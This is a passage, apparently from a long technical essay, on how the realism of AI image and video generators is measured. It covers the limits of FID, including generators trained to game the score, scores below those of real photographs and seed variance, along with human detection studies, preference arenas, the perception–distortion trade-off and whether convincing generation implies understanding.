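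A generator can get the same advantage by accident. Projected FastGAN is a GAN whose discriminator contains a network already trained on ImageNet. Its FID on faces was about the same as StyleGAN2's, but its faces were visibly more distorted. Training against this discriminator probably led the generator to reproduce the ImageNet-like details that affect FID. *Fréchet Wavelet Distance* (2023) reports that DDPM, an early diffusion model, had a better FID on celebrity faces than StyleSwin, a GAN that produced better images. This happened because an ImageNet classifier assigned DDPM's faces to categories in proportions closer to those for real faces.

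Researchers can also lower FID while making images worse. *AdvFD* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained a single noise pattern to add to every image from a generator. The noise was clearly visible, yet FID improved from 3.31 to 2.56. As a stress test, *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) trained a generator to raise its Inception Score to 660, almost three times the 232 of real photographs. The generator's FID was a respectable 2.09, but its images had unnatural colours and obvious defects.

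### Better images with worse scores

FID can also get worse when another quality score improves. Text-to-image diffusion models usually have a setting called guidance, which exaggerates the effect of the user's description on the noise estimate. More guidance makes each picture match its description better. Users can also increase the number of denoising steps, which reduces numerical error in each picture. Lee and Kim examined both settings in Stable Diffusion 1.5, using COCO photographs as the real images. More guidance and more steps both raised ImageReward, a score from a network trained to predict which pictures people prefer, but both made FID worse.

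To find out why, Lee and Kim split FID into parts. FID can be read as the smallest average squared distance the real features would have to move to become the generated ones. In the one-dimensional example, moving each value x to 1 + 2x turns the first bell curve into the second with the smallest average squared move. That average is 2, the same distance the formula gives. With 2,048 numbers per image, each move can be divided among separate directions in feature space, and the average squared distances along these directions add up to FID.

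One direction in feature space accounted for 24% of the FID at 50 steps and for about two-thirds of the increase as the number of steps rose from 15 to 50. It ran from cluttered scenes with many objects to simple pictures of a single subject. With more steps, the generated images became simpler in composition and so less like COCO photographs, which are often cluttered. FID measured a real difference between the two sets, but that difference did not make any picture look worse.

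This result shows that FID measures how closely a set of images resembles a particular reference set, which is not quite the same as perceptual quality. Beautiful portraits against plain backgrounds would also score badly against COCO. Lee and Kim also found that the effect of extra steps changed direction depending on which of six reference collections they used. Replacing Inception-v3 does not necessarily remove the problem. When they repeated the analysis at 50 steps with DINOv2, a newer network that learned from images without labels, simplicity of composition was again the largest single part of the distance.

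### Scores lower than those of real photographs

The most widely reported image scores are for ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels. Researchers compute them by comparing 50,000 generated images with the training set. Yang and colleagues found that ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which are real photographs set aside for testing, have an FID of 1.68 when scored the same way. Many recent generators score lower, at about 1.5 or less, and the best earlier system in Yang and colleagues' comparison scored 1.01. If FID measured realism directly, these generators' images would be more realistic than real photographs.

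Yang and colleagues lowered the score further by training a generator on the distance itself. Researchers had long considered this impractical because a reliable estimate of the covariance takes tens of thousands of images, far more than a computer can process in one training step. Their method, FD-loss, keeps running averages of the features of recently generated images. At each step it calculates the distance from these averages but adjusts the generator using only the newest 1,024 images. It starts with a trained generator, and the only data it needs from real images are the mean and covariance of their features. With Inception-v3's features, a generator that makes each image in one step went from an FID of 2.29 to 0.72.

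Its precision (0.76) and recall (0.68) are also about the same as those of real photographs (0.75 and 0.66). Yet Yang and colleagues say that generated images are still clearly distinguishable from real ones, and participants in their preference study chose real images over those from the strongest generator tested. FID is therefore close to saturation on this benchmark, because better scores no longer reliably indicate better images.

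The 1.68 is often drawn on charts as a line that no generator should be able to cross, but it is not a strict floor. Vashist and colleagues calculated FID for random subsets of the real training images:

| Real images scored | Number of images | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Training subset | 10,000 | 4.13 |
| Training subset | 30,000 | 1.37 |
| Training subset | 50,000 | 0.85 |
| Validation set | 50,000 | 1.68 |

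The FID of each training subset is almost exactly inversely proportional to its number of images, since multiplying the two always gives about 41,000 to 42,500. This suggests that nearly all of the distance comes from estimating a covariance with a limited number of images. A generator that imitated the training set perfectly would have the same estimation error, and would score about 0.85 with 50,000 images. A generator can therefore score between 0.85 and 1.68 without its images being "better than real".

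About half of the validation set's 1.68 probably comes from sample size too. The rest may come mostly from Inception-v3, which was trained on the training images and so classifies them more confidently than photographs it has never processed. The Inception Scores are consistent with this explanation, at about 332 for the 50,000 training images and 232 for the validation images.

A generator trained on the distance can score below 0.85, because it can match the mean and covariance more closely than a random sample of real images does. Yang and colleagues also generated exactly 50 images for each category, which removes some of the chance variation in a random subset. The two groups ran separate calculations, so the small difference between 0.72 and 0.85 may not be meaningful.

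A generator can also score well by reproducing only a small part of the training data. The smallest subset contains less than 1% of the training images, but many researchers would consider its FID of 4.13 a strong result. A program that stored 50,000 training images and returned them on request would score 0.85 without having learned to generate anything.

### Chance differences between training runs

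Papers often rank generators by small differences in FID, and most report one score from one trained model. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) measured how much of such a difference could be due to chance. They trained the same diffusion-type model 25 times, changing only the random seed, which determines the network's initial values, the order of the training images and the noise added to them. They then generated ten sets of images from each model and calculated FID for every set.

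FID scores ranged from 33.59 to 35.69. They varied about 3.2 times as much when the model was retrained (standard deviation 0.44) as when the same model generated new images (0.14). Error bars usually come only from generating new images, so they miss most of the variation. Larger models and longer training did little to reduce the variation, and the standard deviation stayed at roughly 1–2% of the score. In the best case, a lucky seed reached the same FID as an unlucky one with half the computation.

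Dufour and colleagues recommend treating any difference below about 1.3% as inconclusive. That threshold is lenient when each model has been trained only once. If the standard deviation of scores across training runs is 1.3%, the standard deviation of the difference between two runs is 1.3% × √2, or about 1.8%. If the scores follow a bell curve, two runs of the same model would differ by more than 1.3% almost half the time. Chance alone would produce a difference of about 3.6% or more in only one comparison out of twenty.

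In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, two of the strongest earlier models, RAE-XL and REPA-E, have FIDs of 1.16 and 1.17. That difference of under 1% gives no reason to prefer either model. The fall from 2.29 to 0.72 after training on the Fréchet distance is much too large to be luck, but it is hard to know what the lower score means.

### Training on newer features

These results may reflect a weakness in the feature extractor more than in the Fréchet distance, so they don't rule out useful automatic scores. The extractor, Inception-v3, dates from 2015 and was trained only to sort photographs into categories. Yang and colleagues tested this explanation by training generators on the same distance with features from newer networks.

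Distances from different extractors are on different scales. The validation images score 1.68 with Inception-v3 but 56.87 with ConvNeXt-v2, a more recent image network. Yang and colleagues therefore divide each generator's distance by the distance for real validation images:

FDr = FD(generated images, training images) / FD(validation images, training images).

Validation images have a ratio of 1 by definition, and a ratio of 2 means the generated images are twice as far from the training set as the validation images. FDr⁶ is a single score that averages the ratios from six networks: Inception-v3, ConvNeXt-v2, DINOv2, CLIP, MAE and SigLIP 2. MAE was trained to fill in hidden parts of images, and SigLIP 2, like CLIP, was trained on images paired with text. The table shows the results for one small generator.

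| Features used in the extra training | FID | Average ratio over six networks (FDr⁶) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 3.31 | 13.70 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.81 | 10.81 |
| MAE | 6.42 | 6.63 |
| SigLIP 2 | 7.71 | 5.85 |
| Inception-v3, SigLIP 2 and MAE | 0.94 | 4.20 |
| Real validation images, for comparison | 1.68 | 1.00 |

Yang and colleagues judged that the generators trained on newer features drew better-structured objects than the one trained on Inception-v3, even though their FIDs were much higher. Training on SigLIP 2 more than doubled FID, which would usually be read as a serious failure. In the preference study, people also favoured generators trained on the combination of three networks over the original versions, in all three generator families tested. So a Fréchet distance can guide a generator towards better images if the features are good enough.

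For the largest generator of the same family, the average ratio over three networks left out of the extra training (ConvNeXt-v2, DINOv2 and CLIP) fell from about 6.1 to 2.7 after training on the other three. This suggests that the training did more than teach the generators to exploit a different set of features. It is convergent evidence of the kind Campbell and Fiske wanted, but it would be stronger if the networks had nothing in common.

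FDr⁶, the average over all six networks, still shows a gap between generated and real images. The same generator has an FID of 0.77, less than half that of the validation images, but its FDr⁶ is 1.89. Its ratio is 5.77 with CLIP features alone, but well below 1 with Inception-v3, ConvNeXt-v2 and MAE. FDr⁶ could become misleading too, because a generator with a ratio of 0.5 on five networks and 3.5 on the sixth would average exactly 1, the same as real photographs, despite a large remaining fault.

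Training a generator for too long on fixed features can also make its images worse, an instance of Goodhart's law that Gao and colleagues call "Fréchet hacking". Between 50,000 and 75,000 steps of training on Inception-v3's features, one generator's Inception ratio improved by 29.4%, while its CLIP ratio worsened by 8.5%. The team also found pronounced defects in pictures from a generator trained with FD-loss. Their remedy adds another network that keeps learning to find the remaining differences between real and generated images, much like the discriminator in a GAN. Compared with FD-loss alone, this lowered FDr⁶ by 38.0% for one generator and 32.1% for a larger one. A changing feature extractor is presumably harder to exploit than a fixed one, but it would not give forecasters a stable scale for comparing systems from different years.

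### How far the first premise holds

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues criticized FID but considered it highly dependable for tracking a single training run, and they found that very high values were a fairly reliable sign of failure. When small changes to a model's settings improved FID, the images generally seemed better too. The researchers were much more cautious about comparing systems with different designs or training methods, as a history of image generation must do.

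Large differences in FID are still informative. Dufour and colleagues published images of the same scenes from versions of one model with FIDs from 43 down to 3.6, and the pictures clearly improve as the score falls. The first premise is therefore a reasonable approximation for the years in which scores fell from the hundreds or tens to low single figures. It is not safe for scores near or below 1.68, where a generator can halve its FID without a matching improvement in its pictures. A flat FID in that range also would not show that images had stopped improving. To measure further progress in how images look, researchers need to use scores from several feature extractors, including some that the developers did not train on, and check those scores against human judgment.

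## Realism and resolution as people judge them

Researchers can check an automatic score by asking people. They usually show participants equal numbers of photographs and generated images, one at a time, and ask whether each is real or fake. The share of wrong answers, called the human error rate, is 0% if people always tell them apart and 50% if they do no better than guessing.

Zhou, Gordon and colleagues (2019), in *HYPE*, turned this into a standard test with two versions. In the timed version, a computer flashes each image, at first for 500 milliseconds, and then covers it with scrambled patterns that wipe out any afterimage. The exposure gets shorter while the viewer keeps answering correctly and longer after a mistake. Over 150 images it settles near the shortest exposure at which the viewer is right about 75% of the time, so a better generator needs a longer exposure. The untimed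 version is simply the error rate on 50 real and 50 generated images, and it takes a sixth of the time and money. Both versions ranked four GANs similarly on small pictures of celebrity faces:

| Generator | Exposure needed | Human error rate | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN | 439 ms | 50.7% | 131.7 |
| ProGAN | 364 ms | 40.3% | 2.5 |
| BEGAN | about 100 ms (the minimum) | 10.0% | 67.7 |
| WGAN-GP | about 100 ms (the minimum) | 3.8% | 43.6 |

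StyleGAN fooled people most often, although its FID was by far the worst. Zhou and colleagues ran it with a setting that favours typical faces over unusual ones. This probably explains part of the disagreement, because the human error rate measures fidelity but not variety.

### People against automatic scores

*Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) used the untimed test on a much larger scale, with images from 41 models trained on four collections of pictures and 207,000 judgments from more than 1,000 paid participants. It compared the human error rates with 17 automatic metrics. None of the metrics in their usual form correlated strongly with human judgment across the collections. People found diffusion models the most realistic on three of the four collections, but FID often ranked GANs above them.

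The disagreement between FID and human judgments came mostly from the feature extractor. FID should give worse scores to repetitive images, even realistic ones, but Stein and colleagues measured diversity separately and found that repetition in the diffusion models' images did not explain the disagreement. *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?* (Ristori, Bindini and colleagues, 2026) gives correlations between the Fréchet distance and the human error rates from 2023. The ideal correlation is −1, because the distance should fall as people make more errors.

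| Collection | Inception-v3 features (FID) | DINOv2 features |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (tiny pictures of objects) | −0.96 | −0.98 |
| ImageNet | +0.37 | −0.76 |
| Bedrooms | −0.15 | −0.93 |
| Faces | −0.61 | −0.50 |

The newer network is clearly better for ImageNet and bedrooms. For faces, neither correlation is statistically significant because there were only nine generators.

FID matched people's judgments better in *Beyond FID* (Nierula, Melnik and colleagues, 2026), which varied quality within a single design. The study saved one GAN at 24 stages of its training, with FIDs from 20.84 down to 4.68. Twenty participants each judged 720 generated faces and 720 photographs, seeing each for 350 milliseconds. As FID fell, they accepted more of the generated faces as real. On average, they accepted the best generated faces more often than the photographs.

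People's judgments of individual pictures did not always follow FID. They rejected faces with badly drawn glasses or odd skin even from versions with a low FID, and found some faces from weaker versions convincing because the glasses were drawn well. Nierula and colleagues concluded that FID systematically misses such local faults. The overall trend fits the view of Kynkäänniemi and colleagues that FID is most dependable within a single training run.

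### How well people spot generated images and videos

Recent studies differ greatly in how often people can tell AI-generated material from real material. Those on still images also chose their images in different ways. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) analysed an online quiz from August 2024 that used output of roughly average quality. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) used the most convincing of several attempts at each picture. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* (Kramer, Jones and colleagues, 2025) began with invented people, asking ChatGPT to match the setting and general characteristics of real portraits. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) also had AI systems recreate real portraits.

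For video, *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025) compared three ways of generating clips, and *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested everyday scenes such as cooking. Runway's *The Turing Reel* describes a test the company ran on its own video generator in January 2026.

| Study | Participants | Generated material | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kramer and colleagues | 110 | ChatGPT portraits of invented people | 43% |
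| Pavão | 165 | Midjourney v7 pictures of people | 54% |
| Runway | 1,043 | Gen-4.5 videos | 57.1% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | 87 | Videos from Veo 3, LTX Video and Wan VACE | 60% |
| Roca and colleagues | 12,500 | Images from several generators | 62% |
| Xue and colleagues | 973 | Videos from Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney | 62.5% |
| Kim and Kim | 1,664 | ChatGPT and Imagen 3 portraits | 85.2% |

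The lowest and highest figures both come from studies of ChatGPT portraits that took their real photographs from the same public collection. Kim and Kim gave participants four practice images with feedback. Kramer and colleagues gave no feedback, and they adjusted the colour, brightness and blur of each generated face to match its real counterpart. They did this because ChatGPT's images were consistently high in quality while the photographs varied, which could have helped participants identify the generated faces. The two studies may also have used different versions of ChatGPT's image generator. Even so, a spread of 42 percentage points suggests that the design of a test can matter as much as the generator. Comparing such figures by date would therefore be a poor way to measure progress.

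An image's style also affects whether people take it for real. In the quiz that Roca and colleagues analysed, people were right less than half the time about faces from GANs, an older technology, and found images from DALL-E 3 and Midjourney easier to spot. The GANs had learned from amateur photographs, whereas the newer systems tend towards a polished studio look that people have learned to recognise. The quiz was not designed to rank generators, but its result counts against using realism as a measure of capability, since the face GANs could do far less than the newer systems.

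The video studies have similar complications. Sarfraz and colleagues found that people recognised 43% of the clips that Veo 3 made from text as AI-generated, compared with 79% of the clips that LTX Video made by animating a still picture. Each method used a different model, so it is hard to tell whether the method or the model caused the difference. Participants also mistook about half of the real nature clips for AI-generated ones.

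Runway reported that over 90% of participants could not reliably tell its videos from real ones, because only 9.5% got at least 15 out of 20 right. That is a demanding standard for such a short test. Participants were right 57.1% of the time overall, and if each had exactly that true accuracy, only about 8% would get 15 or more right. Across more than 20,000 judgments, 57.1% is well above chance, so people as a group could detect a difference. Each generated clip began from a frame of real footage, which made the generator's task easier, but Runway generated each clip only once and did not pick the best.

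Researchers can correct for people's leaning towards one answer by calculating sensitivity, or d′, which measures how far apart real and generated items seem to a viewer. Xue and colleagues found an average d′ of 0.66. At that sensitivity, an unbiased viewer who sees one clip at a time is expected to answer correctly Φ(d′/2), or 63%, of the time, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the same viewer saw a real and a generated clip side by side and had to pick the fake, the expected share would be Φ(d′/√2), or 68%. Accuracy figures from the two kinds of test are therefore not directly comparable.

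### The ceiling at 50%

Accuracy in a real-or-fake test has a precise mathematical meaning for a perfect observer. Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, give the best possible success rate as

p = ½ + ½ · d_TV.

Here d_TV is the total-variation distance between the distributions of real and generated images. It is 0 when the two are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. People cannot be more accurate than the perfect observer, so their accuracy sets a minimum for the distance. The 62.5% that Xue and colleagues measured implies a distance of at least 2 × 0.625 − 1 = 0.25. An accuracy of 50% implies only a minimum of 0, which holds for any two distributions.

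Suppose a company releases three generators in turn, with distances of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the remaining differences are too subtle for people to notice. A perfect observer would be right 95%, 80% and 65% of the time. People would be right 50% of the time about all three, so they wouldn't see the progress.

If generated faces were indistinguishable from real ones, people would be right about 50% of the time, so accuracy below 50% does not indicate further progress. Kramer and colleagues estimated that their participants correctly identified about 62% of real faces but only 20% of generated ones. Reversing every answer would have given better than chance accuracy, so the two sets of faces did differ in some visible way, and people misread the difference.

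People can still tell some kinds of generated images from real ones. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) found that people did better than chance on faces. AI models can also detect differences that people miss. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 AI models on the portraits from the earlier study by Kim and Kim. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 92.8%, against 88.5% for people in their twenties. The distance between those real and generated portraits is therefore at least about 0.86 by the formula above.

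Researchers could use such detectors to extend the scale beyond human ability, but the scale would then no longer measure realism as people judge it. When Ristori and colleagues trained networks to recognise images from one generator, the networks often failed almost completely on images from others, because they had learned the first generator's traces rather than general signs of a fake. A developer who removed such traces would improve the detector-based score without changing anything a person could see.

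### Preference arenas

Preference arenas avoid the ceiling by comparing generators with one another instead of with photographs. On LMArena, one of the largest, a user types a description, gets pictures from two models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. On the usual scale, the probability that model A beats model B is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

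where R_A and R_B are their ratings. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes, and *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that a lead of 400 means odds of about 10 to 1.

These ratings have no maximum. If each new model won 64% of votes against the one before, the top rating would rise by 100 points with every release. Voters might choose a picture because it is more realistic, but also because it has brighter colours, legible lettering or a closer match to what they asked for. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) reasonably calls arenas the closest proxy to user satisfaction, but users may be more satisfied with a picture that is no more realistic.

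Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, tested how much taste could affect a ranking. They asked 47 participants to rank a set of faces, telling them that all were AI-generated, although half were photographs. Some participants ranked by image quality and others by aesthetic preference. They then simulated an arena in which attractive generated faces competed against less attractive real ones. The generated faces finished about 124 points ahead, equivalent to winning two votes in three. Among participants told to judge only quality, the lead was still about 117 points. Real photographs cannot be less realistic than generated ones, so these votes must have reflected something other than realism.

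Asking voters separate questions helps show why they prefer one image to another. *BAFIS* (2026) collected votes on bias, image quality and match to the description in each of 459 contests. DALL-E 3 did worse than FLUX.1-dev on perceived image quality, but its results on the other two criteria did not follow the same pattern. An arena that records only one overall vote cannot separate these reasons, and its ratings could rise for years after people could no longer tell the pictures from photographs.

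### The perception–distortion trade-off

A picture can look real and still be wrong. This matters most in image restoration, where a program tries to recover an original from a blurred, noisy or shrunken copy. Blau and Michaeli distinguish two qualities of the result. Distortion is how much the restored image differs from the original. Perceptual quality is how much restored images in general resemble natural ones, and they define it as

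d(p_X, p_X̂),

where p_X is the distribution of natural images, p_X̂ is the distribution of restored ones, and d is a distance between them. Lower is better. *Rethinking Lossy Compression* (2019) gives an extreme example. A program that ignored its input and returned random real photographs would have perfect perceptual quality and terrible distortion.

Enlarging a picture fourfold in each direction shows how the two conflict. A 256 × 256 picture has 65,536 pixels, and the enlarged version has 1,048,576. The original supplies one pixel's worth of information for every 16 pixels in the result, so the program has to invent the other 15. Many different large pictures would shrink to the same small one, so the small one can't be used to tell which is right.

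Suppose that one pixel covers the edge of a hair, and that the bright side is equally likely to be on the left (+1) or on the right (−1). The program has three kinds of option:

- It can return the average, 0, which is a grey smear. The squared error is always 1, the lowest average possible, but no real edge looks like that.
- It can pick +1 or −1 at random. The result always looks like a real edge, but the squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, for an average of 2.
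- It can compromise by picking +a or −a at random, with a between 0 and 1. The average squared error is then 1 + a², and each result is 1 − a away from looking like a real edge.

Making the result look more real therefore increases the average error. Blau and Michaeli describe the limit with a function P(D), the best perceptual quality that any program can achieve with an average distortion of at most D:

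P(D) = min d(p_X, p_X̂), subject to E[Δ(X, X̂)] ≤ D,

where Δ is the chosen measure of the difference between the original X and the restored image X̂. In the example, P(D) = 1 − √(D − 1) for D between 1 and 2. They proved that when the damaged copy has lost information, a trade-off of this kind exists for every distortion measure, so a cleverer measure of error cannot remove it. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) describes how the theory now also covers compression, where file size is a third quantity to trade against the other two.

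A program can improve both realism and accuracy until it nears the limit, where making an image sharper also makes it less accurate. For example, an enlarged security photograph might show a convincing face that doesn't belong to anyone who was there. Text-to-image systems usually have no original image to match, so tests of their realism don't measure accuracy.

### More pixels from the same model

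Resolution is the number of pixels in a picture, and developers can raise it without training a model to depict anything new. For example, they can attach an upscaler, a separate network trained to enlarge pictures. Sarfraz and colleagues report that early video generators such as Google's Imagen Video worked this way, with later networks enlarging an earlier network's output. If the first network draws a horse with five legs, the upscaler will probably add realistic detail to all five legs without correcting the error.

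The other common method is to generate images in a compressed form, called a latent space. An encoder network learns to reduce pictures to far fewer numbers, and a decoder learns to turn those numbers back into pixels. The diffusion model works only on the compressed version, and the decoder adds the fine texture at the end. LTX Video compresses its data by a factor of 192, so for five seconds of 768 × 512 video at 24 frames a second, the model produces about 740,000 numbers instead of about 142 million colour values. With this saving, an NVIDIA H100 chip can generate the clip in two seconds. A better encoder and decoder can therefore make higher resolutions practical even if the diffusion model has learned nothing more about how things such as horses look.

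Resolution is still more than cosmetic, because small lettering and distant faces need enough pixels to be recognisable, and a model that draws them well has more to get right. Higher resolution also exposes mistakes. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, people's error rate in judging StyleGAN faces was 50.7% when the faces were 64 pixels wide but only 27.6% when they were 1,024 pixels wide. Resolution may not account for the whole difference, since the two sets came from different collections of photographs. Even so, a realism score is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the pictures.

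### Why large gains in realism still count

The best argument for these measures applies to large gains from a low starting point. If a feature appears in a share a of real images and a share b of generated ones, the distance d_TV between the two distributions is at least |a − b|. If 10% of a model's horses have five legs and no real horses do, the distance is at least 0.1, and an observer who counts legs can correctly tell real images from generated ones 55% of the time. The same reasoning applies to shadows that fall the wrong way and arms that bend where there is no joint. A generator cannot get close to real photographs while it often makes such mistakes, so it has to learn the regularities that prevent them.

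Early results fit this argument. Zhou and colleagues found that newer GANs produced better images of lemons, but their images of French horns remained unconvincing. A lemon is mostly colour and texture, while a French horn has tubes that must connect. A generator that started to fool people with images of French horns would almost certainly have learned something about the instrument's structure.

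The argument is weaker for people than for a perfect observer, because people check only some features. Participants in Pavão's study spent an average of 7.3 seconds on each picture, and the quickest answers were little better than guesses. In Kim and Kim's study, phone users who relied on texture, a painted look or intuition did better than others, and no other cue had a reliable effect. Raising the human error rate from 4% to 40% is hard without coherent faces and bodies, but raising it from 45% to 50% might take only more realistic skin.

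## Whether making convincing images requires understanding them

A generator has to learn some regularities of the visual world to make images that resemble real photographs. Many researchers go further and argue that a network that makes convincing images must understand what they show. An early version of this argument appears in OpenAI's 2016 blog post *Generative models*, which quotes the physicist Richard Feynman: "What I cannot create, I do not understand."

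Taken literally, Feynman's sentence means that anyone who understands something can create it. That doesn't support the argument, which depends on the converse, that anyone who can create something understands it. The converse isn't true in general, since a photocopier produces images without understanding them.

OpenAI's own argument was based on compression. The 1.2 million photographs in ImageNet take up about 200 gigabytes at 256 × 256 pixels, while a typical generator of the time had about 100 megabytes of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. That leaves about 80 bytes per photograph, far too few to store it, so the network has to find regularities that many photographs share. OpenAI expected it to start with simple ones, such as neighbouring pixels having similar colours, and eventually to learn about objects, backgrounds and their usual arrangements. OpenAI described the "deeper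 promise" of the work as giving computers an understanding of the world through training.

Set out in full, the argument has three premises:

1. Realistic images obey the structure of the world, such as the shapes of objects and the way light falls on them.
2. A network that matches realistic images must represent that structure.
3. That representation can serve other tasks, such as recognising objects or judging distances.

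In this argument, understanding means having a representation useful for such tasks. Whether a network understands in a richer sense is a separate question.

The premise about realistic images is fairly safe, because photographs record light from real things, but they leave a lot out, such as the weight of a box or what is behind a wall. The other two premises need evidence, and OpenAI had a little evidence for the one about other tasks. One of its GANs learned to recognise handwritten digits with 99.14% accuracy from ten labelled examples of each digit. But the discriminator did the recognising, not the generator that drew the pictures.

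### Good samples without a good model

Many generative models assign a probability to every possible image. Researchers can test such a model by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities it assigns to photographs that were not in its training data. This average is called the log-likelihood, and a high value means that the model has learned regularities that carry over to new photographs. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) showed that a model can produce good-looking samples without having learned such regularities.

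A simple example is a program that stores a large number of training images and returns one at random. Its samples look perfect, but its log-likelihood on new photographs is very poor because it gives almost no probability to anything it hasn't stored.

The opposite can also happen. Suppose that p is an excellent model and q produces only random noise. A program that uses p for 1% of its samples and q for the other 99% has the distribution

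r(x) = 0.01 · p(x) + 0.99 · q(x).

Since r(x) is at least 0.01 · p(x),

log r(x) ≥ log p(x) − log 100 ≈ log p(x) − 4.61.

The program outputs noise 99% of the time, yet its log-likelihood is at most 4.61 nats (units of natural logarithm) per image below that of the excellent model. A 32 × 32 colour image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the gap is at most 0.0015 nats per number. Real models can differ by thousands of nats on images of this size, so nobody would notice the gap.

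If q returns stored training images instead of noise, 99% of the samples look perfect and the loss is still at most 4.61 nats. Someone who looks only at the samples therefore learns almost nothing about p, the only part of the program that has learned anything general.

Theis and colleagues extended the point to other tasks. If the mixture has to classify an image x, the weight it gives to the excellent model's answer is

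α = 1 / (1 + 99 · q(x)/p(x)).

For a real photograph, p(x) is far larger than the probability of getting the same picture from random noise, so α is almost exactly 1. The program would therefore classify photographs about as well as the excellent model, even though almost all the images it produced would be noise.

No developer would build such a program, and these examples show only that good samples do not guarantee a good model. In practice, models that produce good samples may often be good models. Theis and colleagues mention a 2013 study by Gerhard and colleagues in which models with a higher log-likelihood also fooled people more often. That study used small image patches, and all its models had the same kind of training objective, so the correlation might not hold for more varied models.

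Memorisation is also harder to rule out than it may seem. Developers often print each generated image beside the most similar training image to show that the generator is not copying. Theis and colleagues found that shifting a small photograph by only two pixels, which hardly changed how it looked, could make a different training image the closest match. A program that stored slightly shifted copies could pass the test.

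### Teaching a classifier with generated images

A more practical test is whether generated images can replace real ones as training data. Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, replaced every training photograph in ImageNet with a generated image of the same category, trained a standard classifier on the generated images, and tested it on real photographs. If a generator has captured how each category looks, the classifier should do about as well as one trained on photographs.

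BigGAN-deep was a leading GAN at the time. VQ-VAE-2 and HAM belong to other families of generators, whose training is based on likelihood.

| Images used to train the classifier | Width in pixels | FID | Accuracy on real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 128 | – | 68.82% |
| BigGAN-deep | 128 | 4.22 | 40.64% |
| HAM | 128 | 46.05 | 54.05% |
| Real photographs | 256 | – | 73.09% |
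| BigGAN-deep | 256 | 11.78 | 42.65% |
| VQ-VAE-2 | 256 | 38.05 | 54.83% |

BigGAN-deep had a much better FID than either rival, but a classifier trained on its images did much worse. Ravuri and Vinyals also identified categories in which BigGAN-deep had failed to capture what the real photographs look like. When they added generated images to a training set of real photographs, the best set of generated images raised the share of photographs whose correct category was among the classifier's top five guesses by only 0.2%, and every other set made the classifier worse.

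This is good evidence against treating a low FID as a sign that a generator has learned what categories look like. It is weaker evidence about understanding, because the test measures the information in the pictures, and a program that stored ImageNet would score the same as the real photographs. The comparison also covers only three generators from 2019, and FID is least reliable for comparing systems with different designs.

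### Pictures assembled from patches

Memorisation poses a puzzle for diffusion models in particular. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, start from the fact that a diffusion model that learned its task perfectly would only reproduce its training images. Given a noisy image x, the estimate of the original with the smallest squared error is a weighted average of the training images xᵢ:

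estimate = Σ wᵢ · xᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp( −‖x − √a · xᵢ‖² / (2(1 − a)) ).

The number a falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as training adds noise, and rises again as the model removes noise. The closer x is to a training image, the more weight that image gets.

Suppose the training set consists of two one-pixel images, one black (−1) and one white (+1). When a is 0.5 and the noisy pixel has a value of 0.3, the white image gets a weight of 0.70, so the next step moves the pixel towards white. If the pixel has reached 0.5 by the time a is 0.9, the white image's weight is above 0.9999. Moving towards an image increases its weight, which moves the pixel further towards it, so every picture ends as a copy of one training image. Since diffusion models usually produce new pictures, they must fall short of their training objective in some useful way.

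Kamb and Ganguli traced this to two limits of convolutional networks, a common design for processing images. At each step, such a network adjusts each pixel using only a window of nearby pixels, and it applies the same rule everywhere in the picture. The best denoiser within these limits uses nearly the same formula as before, but compares the window around each pixel with windows from anywhere in the training images. Different parts of a picture can therefore copy different training images, producing a mosaic of small patches.

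They illustrate this with a training set of one all-black and one all-white image, and a window of 3 × 3 pixels. The finished picture can be any pattern in which each pixel has the majority colour of its window. For example, it can have black and white stripes two pixels wide, although neither training image has stripes. The number of possible pictures grows exponentially with their size.

To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli gave their formula and trained networks the same starting noise and compared the resulting pictures. The formula requires no training, only a window size for each stage, which they matched to the networks. They measured agreement with r², the share of the variation in pixel values that the formula accounts for. For the best-matching network on each of four collections of small images, the median r² was between 0.94 and 0.96.

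The theory also explains extra limbs. The window shrinks as the noise clears, to less than about five pixels wide in the late stages. The network may therefore add a trouser leg in one place without any information about how many legs there are elsewhere. The formula reproduced the three-legged trousers and three-armed tops that the trained networks made.

The premise that a network must represent the structure of realistic images to match them holds for these networks only at a small scale. Their new pictures were convincing patch by patch, but the networks did not represent how many legs a pair of trousers has. OpenAI's compression argument is compatible with this, because learning which patches are common also helps to compress images.

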